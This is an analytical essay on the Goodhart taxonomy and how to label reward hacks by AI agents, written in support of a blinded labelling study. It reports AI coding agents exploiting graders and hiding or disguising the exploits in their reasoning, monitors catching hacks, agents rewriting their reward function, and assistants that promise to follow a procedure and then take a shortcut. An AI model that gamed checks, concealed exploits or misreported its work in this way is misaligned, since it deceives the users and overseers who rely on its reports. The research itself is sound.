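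Attempts to conceal an exploit would be better evidence of a competing goal. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), an AI judge labelled whether an agent's reasoning acknowledged, hid or disguised each confirmed hack. In one group of experiments, 30% of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's hacks and 100% of Gemma-3-12B's were hidden or disguised. Reasoning that omits a hack may just be incomplete, so these labels don't establish an intention to deceive.

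The proper test for an adversary is to vary what the agent knows or stands to gain, and two studies come close to it. Thaman made the tasks harder but kept the same exploits available, so that honest work took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. Zhong and colleagues changed what the agent knew. In one task, attackers that could read the verifier's code found a particular way to inflate their score on two occasions, while none of 49 attempts without access found it.

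Both results fit an agent that considers the proxy when weighing its options. But a model that had learned during training to take shortcuts on long tasks would respond to harder tasks in the same way. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objected early on that "adversarial" was too broad to be a useful category, and these cases support that objection. The label could cover an agent that follows an instruction to cheat, one that saves effort and one that hides what it did, and a developer would probably want to respond differently to each.

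### How to run a labelling study

Belenky and colleagues propose, as future work, labeling every run in the dataset with its Goodhart category and the verifier defect that made it possible. No one has yet published such a labeling, but similar studies of reward hacks suggest how to do it well.

The rules should define U and V for each task before anyone starts labelling. When o3 copied the grader's answers, the output was correct, so Thaman recorded the run as both a success and an exploit. Nothing went wrong if V is a correct list of records, but the run was worthless if V is evidence that the model can analyze a log. Raters with different ideas of V would disagree even if they understood the four categories perfectly. Raters should also label the mechanism and the adversary separately, because an order of precedence like Thaman's would hide the overlap between them.

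Several people should label each case without seeing one another's answers, the existing exploit types or the name of the model. They also shouldn't know whether someone told the agent to cheat, because knowing this would push them towards "adversarial". Such an instruction is hard to hide. Bercovich and colleagues published versions of 3,632 hacks with references to the instruction removed, but Belenky and colleagues flagged 1,246 of them as still revealing it. The other 2,386 would be a better starting point.

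Raters need to see the whole record of a run. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two AI judges agreed on 41 cases of reward hacking in a task whose data contained no signal. In all 41, the evidence was in the sequence of steps and was not directly visible in the code. It is harder to decide whether raters should see the agent's own explanations. An AI monitor in the Terminal Wrench study caught 82% of hacks with the explanations and 44% without them, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A labelling study could show the explanations to only half the raters. If mainly those raters applied the adversarial label, the label would depend more on how agents talk about their actions than on what they do.

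The rating form should include "other" and "no failure" as options. Without them, the four categories will seem to cover every case because raters have to choose one. The sample should also include honest attempts that passed, since regressional errors would appear there.

For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers independently judged whether each generated run contained a hack and of what type. They accepted about 81% of the samples, with a kappa of 0.82, and rejected more samples of the subjective types. The researchers then removed the rejected samples. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a test of a taxonomy should keep disputed cases in its results because they are among the most informative.

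Raw agreement would be misleading if one category dominates. If two raters each called 90% of the cases adversarial and the rest causal, they would agree on 82% by chance, so even 90% agreement would mean a kappa of only 0.44. The sample also has to be large enough to estimate kappa precisely. In the study of how agents' reasoning treats their hacks, a blinded human labelled 150 episodes and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 87%, for a kappa of 0.70. If two raters agreed on 70% of 150 cases and chance agreement were 40%, kappa would be 0.50 with a margin of error of about 0.12, which is small enough to distinguish it from 0.8 but not from 0.6.

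Finally, the rules should work on exploits their authors had not seen. Wang and colleagues warn that a fixed collection of known hacks can itself become a target, with developers tuning their detectors to old exploits and missing new ones. Researchers can also fit a taxonomy too closely to old cases. To test for this, they could write the rules using Terminal Wrench and then apply them, unchanged, to exploits found by later models. They could also ask raters to predict from the label alone which repair will work, before anyone tries it.

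## Disagreements over definitions and over where a case belongs

Until someone runs such a labelling study, published usage is the best evidence of whether people mean the same thing by the four terms. Authors often paraphrase loosely, so a difference in wording matters only if it would change how a real case is labelled.

### Five versions of the definitions

Here are five published sets of definitions, restated with V for the goal and U for the proxy.

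| Source | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) | Selecting for U also selects for the difference between U and V | Where U is extreme, the world may differ from the one in which people saw the correlation | U and V correlate for non-causal reasons, so acting on U may not move V | Optimizing U gives adversaries a reason to tie their own goal to it |
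| Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) | Selecting for an imperfect U also selects for noise | Selection leads to a region where the old relationship no longer holds | The regulator's own action makes the relationship collapse | An agent with different goals makes it collapse |
| *Embedded Agency* (2019) | U and V correlate less than perfectly | Optimization leaves the range where the correlation exists | Raising U fails to raise V because the correlation was not causal in the right way | Agents make U worse by intelligently manipulating it |
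| Gao and colleagues (2022) | U depends on noisy features | The reward model fails on outputs unlike its training data | Selecting on a feature that correlates with V does not raise V | The policy actively manipulates U |
| Belenky and colleagues (2026) | The correlation degrades under optimization pressure | Past a threshold, more optimization makes V worse | U and V share a cause, and optimizing U does not move it | An optimizer actively exploits the gap between U and V |

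The definition of regressional Goodhart has changed. In the first four rows, U is an imprecise measure of V. It also reflects something else, and a search for high U picks up some of that too. Belenky and colleagues instead describe a correlation that gets worse under pressure. This is close to Manheim and Garrabrant's general definition of a Goodhart effect, so it fits all four categories, not just the regressional one. Belenky and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a coding agent to "make it fast". With normal effort, fast code tends to be well engineered, but an agent that optimizes hard for speed writes code nobody can maintain. Under the earlier definitions this would be an extremal failure, because the relationship between speed and good engineering holds over the ordinary range and breaks beyond it.

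The newer wording has some statistical basis, because even independent, normally distributed error weakens the correlation between the score U and the goal V among the top scorers. If the goal and the error have equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 across all candidates but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by score. Each extra point of U still means half a point of V on average.

Extremal failure was first defined by where the proxy fails, but the 2026 version defines it by what happens to V, so some cases are classified differently. The clerk who types a stray 1 at random causes a regressional failure by Garrabrant's definition, because the slips have nothing to do with the players. By the 2026 definition, the same table also shows extremal failure, because average V rises and then falls as the cut-off goes up.

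Definitions of causal Goodhart differ on whether the optimizer must misunderstand the causal relationships. Manheim and Garrabrant say that a causal failure requires no misunderstanding, as in their example of windmills that change the wind. Later in 2018, Manheim described "causal model failure" as acting on a model that misrepresents causal relationships, which seems to exclude the windmills. Manheim and Garrabrant also use "shared cause" for the variable that the regulator sets, whereas Belenky and colleagues use it for the variable that stays fixed while the optimizer acts on the proxy. Gao and colleagues describe causal Goodhart as a generalization of the regressional kind, so in their usage a failure can be both.

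The adversarial category has widened over time. Garrabrant's adversary has its own goal and knows that somebody is using the proxy. It need not be a person, since Garrabrant also worried that a search for plans could turn up one that serves some other purpose. Gao and colleagues require only that the policy actively manipulate the proxy. In one of the 2026 examples, a language model has learned from human feedback to be agreeable, so it goes along with ambiguous requests. Belenky and colleagues say that the training signal itself acts as the adversary in this case. But a training signal has no goal or knowledge, and counting it as an adversary would make nearly any optimization of a flawed proxy adversarial.

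### Cases that people have put in different categories

Writers have given at least three labels to an agent's tampering with its own reward signal. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* calls it causal, because the agent acts on something that affects the proxy U without going through the goal V. For example, an agent that is supposed to deliver diamonds in a simple game rewrites the reward function to reward rocks. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* tentatively treats such tampering as adversarial, because the agent finds it easier to deceive its principal than to do the work. Demski and Garrabrant were undecided about whether it was extremal, causal or a fifth type.

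Krakovna and Kumar also had doubts about their own classification. They classed the choice of a reward function's general form as regressional and mistakes within that form as extremal, but they were unsure about the boundary because a poor choice of form could also cause extremal failures. They found no fixed place for adversarial failures, because an adversary can exploit any difference between U and V. In an update, they moved the problem of a trained model developing its own goal out of the part of their scheme that corresponds to causal failures. They concluded that this problem can take any of the four forms from the main system's perspective.

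Predictive policing is similarly hard to classify. A system forecasts more crime in certain neighborhoods, more police go there and find more crime, and the new records reinforce the forecast. Manheim leaves such feedback loops out of a list of multi-agent failures, but adds that a related loop, in systems trained by self-play, is a case of model insufficiency, which would make it extremal. However, the loop runs through the system's effect on its own data, and Manheim and Garrabrant classify such failures as causal.

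A writer on an online forum found it hard to classify cases when applying the taxonomy to an everyday proxy, agreement between people. In one case, as people gain power, others give way to them more often in arguments. The writer labelled this adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again, and invited readers to argue that it was extremal.

This wavering was partly over the factual question of whether others deliberately flatter a powerful person or defer without meaning to. Deliberate flattery looks adversarial. Unintended deference looked regressional to the writer, because power then seemed to be a noise variable that happens to raise agreement. Better definitions would not settle which of these is happening in a given conversation.

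The writer also had trouble with two of the boundaries. Many of the causal examples seemed to fit just as well under regressional. Regressional and extremal errors seemed to be the same type of error at very different scales. For example, having some power over the person who agrees with you is regressional, while being the dictator of a small country is extremal. The writer kept the distinction anyway, drawing the line at the normal range of human experience, and argued that it is useful to warn people against overrating agreement from those they have power over, but not against accidentally becoming dictators.

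A reader proposed another distinction, in which a proxy suffers from regressional Goodhart if it stops working as soon as you optimize it, and from extremal Goodhart if it works for a while first. The reader's regressional example was an empty inbox, which is a fair sign that you have dealt with your email until you set up a filter that deletes everything. By Garrabrant's definition that is a causal failure, because the filter empties the inbox without you dealing with the email. The proposal also reverses the original meaning of regressional Goodhart, since Garrabrant advises someone who faces only regressional error to keep choosing the highest score.

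One writer and one reader are no substitute for independent raters, but both had read the definitions and were trying to apply them.

### A theorem filed under regressional

A theorem in *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) offers a more formal test. The paper studies cases where a user tells an AI assistant how to do a task as well as what to produce. For example, an auditor might tell the assistant to open each file individually, and the assistant might agree but then process all fifty files with a single batch command. Shin measured the difference between how often models agreed to follow the procedure and how often they followed it, according to their logs.

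In the main experiment, six models from 2024 and 2025 never followed the procedure in the 60 sessions with a plain request. Claude Sonnet 4 promised to follow it in all ten of its sessions but never did. But when the request explicitly forbade batch reading, four of the six models read at least 90% of the files individually, while GPT-4o read none that way and Llama 3.3 only 10%.

The theorem is meant to explain the gap. It assumes that the reward depends only on the text the model writes, that the user cares only about what the model does, and that the same text can go with different actions. Many policies then earn the highest possible reward, even though some serve the user better than others. Shin calls this regressional Goodhart, in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, and explains the term as a correlation that breaks at the optimum.

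Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of regressional Goodhart doesn't fit the theorem. In their model, the proxy U is the goal V plus noise, so both V and noise can raise the score. In the theorem, the reward doesn't depend on V. Suppose an assistant either promises to read each file or doesn't, and either reads each file or takes a shortcut, with all four combinations equally common. If the reward counts only the promise, the assistant reads each file in 50% of the rewarded sessions, the same as in all sessions. Selection hasn't favored noise at the expense of the goal, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the assistant reads the files.

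Something else must therefore push compliance down towards zero. In the last step of the proof, Shin assumes that models drift towards whatever behavior takes the least effort. This is plausible, but it is not among the theorem's listed assumptions. Shin's experiments support it to some extent. Removing the batch tool took away an easier alternative while leaving the reward exactly as noisy as before, and average compliance rose from 0% to about 75%. However, easier alternatives do not fully explain low compliance. In a task that required models to mask personal data before analyzing it, models followed the procedure in only 4% of sessions, even though there was no batch tool.

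The right label depends on whose definitions one uses. Krakovna and Kumar describe almost the same mathematical situation, in which the proxy doesn't depend on something that matters and so has far more maxima than the goal does. Their example is a robot whose reward doesn't change if it breaks a vase, and they classify it as extremal, through model insufficiency. Garrabrant's causal category also fits if promises normally go together with compliance, because training then produces promises without compliance. The theorem also satisfies the 2026 definition of adversarial, since an optimizer exploits a gap. Of these, causal seems closest to the original taxonomy. But "the reward leaves out what the user cares about" is more informative than any of the four labels, and it points directly to Shin's own remedy of checking the logs.

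Shin describes regressional Goodhart as a correlation that breaks, and Belenky and colleagues used very similar wording a month later. The two papers treat different problems, so this newer meaning may be spreading.

### Whether regressional failure is Goodhart's law at all

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues for removing the regressional category, because Goodhart's law describes a measure that becomes worse when people aim at it. A scout who picks players by height will miss the best player because height is an imperfect guide to ability, but it was equally imperfect before the scout started using it. The post discusses a looser version of the law that covers every failure to achieve a goal by optimizing a proxy for it, but favors a stricter version that counts only the losses beyond those that an imperfect correlation makes unavoidable.

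This objection is correct for normally distributed error, where each extra point of U continues to mean the same gain in V. The post limits its argument to such cases, in which a higher score is still better on average. In the clerk's table, however, independent random error alone makes the measure worse at the top. Whether a regressional case is ordinary imprecision or an instance of Goodhart's law therefore depends on how the error is distributed, and dropping the whole category would exclude cases like the clerk's.

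The post also concedes that even the harmless cases may surprise people, who tend to expect too much from a strong correlation. That would be a reason to keep the word as a warning.

Its complaint about the adversarial category is that it lumps together failures with little in common. The post suggests some subdivisions, based on how somebody has set the agent's incentives wrongly:

- **The best outcome is wrong.** The behavior that earns the most reward is not the behavior the designer wanted.
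- **The incentives are wrong along the way.** Suppose a government takes 10% of incomes up to $50,000 and 15% of the whole income above that. Earning one dollar more than $50,000 then costs about $2,500. In an AI example, an agent learning to cross a room kept collecting penalties and rarely reached a reward, so it learned to walk out of bounds, which ended the episode at no cost.
- **The agent controls the report.** Executives at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, earned bonuses for high reported earnings and inflated the figures.

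The post leaves open whether the last of these belongs with an AI system that seizes its reward signal. Its author called the subdivisions half-baked, but they are useful because each suggests where to look for the mistake.

The remaining objection is that the categories are defined in mixed terms, some by statistics and one by who is involved. The post's author had mostly accepted this mixture by the time of writing, reasoning that Goodhart's law may be too varied for any single formalism. The author may have conceded too much, because much of the confusion over labels comes from the mixture.

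### Who causes a failure and how it happens

In a reply to the post, Manheim agreed that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and pointed to later work on it. The main claim of that work, as Manheim summarized it, is that every multi-agent failure is a single-agent failure with a different origin, either misaligned goals or a lack of coordination. Manheim added that the work had cleared up less of the confusion than hoped.

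Manheim's later paper lists four single-agent failures, which are not the same as the original four. It keeps regressional and causal failure, splits extremal failure into model insufficiency and change in regime, and leaves adversarial failure off the list. It treats other agents as ways of setting off one of these four failures. They may do so by accident, as when several agents together push a system past a limit that none could reach alone. They may also fail to coordinate, exploit what a victim is known to optimize, feed it false or filtered data, or take over its goal.

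Poker shows why other agents are hard to allow for. Players treat an opponent's bet as evidence about that opponent's cards, so a player with a strong hand can bet low to draw more money out of the others. To guard against this, each player has to model what the others believe, including what they believe about everyone else. No player can do that exactly, so they all use simplified models, which Manheim argues are bound to fail under enough optimization.

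The claim that multi-agent failures are single-agent failures is partly true by definition. Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent harms its own interests because of what others do, and says this happens in one of the four listed ways. A multi-agent failure of any other kind would therefore show that the list was incomplete. Manheim calls the list complete, which is a stronger claim than Garrabrant's "at least four".

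Using "adversarial" to name who causes a failure and the other words to name how it happens works well as a proposal about vocabulary, because one case can then rightly carry two labels. In a footnote, Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes grades. If the teacher is the person using the grades to pursue a goal, they call this metric manipulation, which is causal. If the teacher works for someone else who relies on the grades, they treat the same change as a separate case, to discuss along with other agents. They also list the ordinary cobra effect under adversarial failures while describing it as a form of causal Goodhart.

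Requiring raters to choose a single label for each failure would make them seem to disagree more than they do. Suppose two raters sort 100 failures, 60 of which involve another agent, and the regressional, extremal and causal mechanisms are equally common among those 60 and among the other 40. One rater writes "adversarial" whenever there is another agent, while the other always names the mechanism. They agree about every fact, but their labels match in only 40 cases, for a kappa of 0.31. If they recorded the mechanism and the presence of another agent separately, their kappa would be 1 on both questions.

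Both answers are useful to somebody who has to fix the problem. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping a metric secret from the people it measures, at least when they are not superintelligent. Secrecy could stop a basketball player from lying about height, but it would not help a scout whose own search leads to Robert Wadlow.

Two labels would not settle every dispute, because people would still have to decide whether a policy trained on U counts as an agent with its own goal, and the mechanisms overlap in the ways the forum writer noticed.

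### Sorting by structure, function and randomness

Mateusz's 2025 typology, which asks whether the optimizer misunderstood structure (what affects what), function (the form of an effect) or randomness, already keeps the adversary separate from the mechanism. Applying both schemes to some familiar cases gives the following results:

| Case | Garrabrant's categories | What the optimizer got wrong |
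|---|---|---|
| A drug lowers a fever and leaves the infection | Causal | Structure |
| A gauge reads too low in strong winds | Extremal | Function |
| A clerk's random slips inflate some scores | Regressional | Randomness or structure |
| Many new windmills slow the wind | Causal | Structure |
| Enron times its maintenance to move electricity prices | Adversarial, plus a mechanism | Depends on what the market's designers believed |
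| An assistant promises to read each file and takes a shortcut | Regressional according to Shin, otherwise causal or extremal | Structure |

The typology handles the last case better. The reward's designer assumed that rewarding the text would also affect the behavior, but it didn't. We can classify the case without deciding whether anything was extreme or whether the model had a goal of its own.

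It handles the clerk's case no better. An appendix to the typology classifies regressional Goodhart under structure, although slips that occur by chance would seem to belong under randomness, and the scout is misled by misjudging how often they happen. The appendix puts it there because selecting for U raises the noise as well as the goal, whereas a purely random variable in a causal diagram can't respond to anything. The main text treats simple additive noise on the target as mild because it doesn't change which action is best. Mateusz counts something as a Goodhart failure only if the optimizer, on seeing the result, would wish it had acted differently. By that standard, a scout with normally distributed errors has not suffered a Goodhart failure, which is close to what *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argued.

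The distinction between structural and functional errors can also be unclear. One of Mateusz's examples of a functional error is the belief that light drinkers were healthier than non-drinkers. Many of the non-drinkers turned out to have a history of alcohol abuse, and the apparent benefit mostly vanished once researchers adjusted for that. As Mateusz says, the supposed curve relating drinking to health had the wrong shape, but this was because a variable was missing, which is a structural error.

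Mateusz points out that one has to get the structure right before one can get the function right, and usually the function before the randomness. Raters could therefore settle such cases by recording the mistake that comes first in this order, which in the alcohol case is the structure. Garrabrant's categories have no natural order, so raters could not use this rule with them.

The typology's other dimension, how the mistake arose, is harder to apply, especially when the optimizer's own action seems to have made a belief false. Mateusz acknowledges that, strictly speaking, an action can't make a correct causal diagram wrong. It only seems to when the diagram was already missing something, so the windmill builder's beliefs were arguably incomplete from the start.

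On balance the typology sorts these cases somewhat more cleanly, mainly because it removes the adversary from the list of mechanisms, but it requires a rater to know what the optimizer believed. A scout can explain the choice of player, but a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons has no written diagram to inspect. For an agent's exploit, the relevant beliefs may be those of whoever wrote the tests. Two raters who reconstruct those beliefs differently will disagree about structure and function as readily as others have disagreed about causal and extremal.
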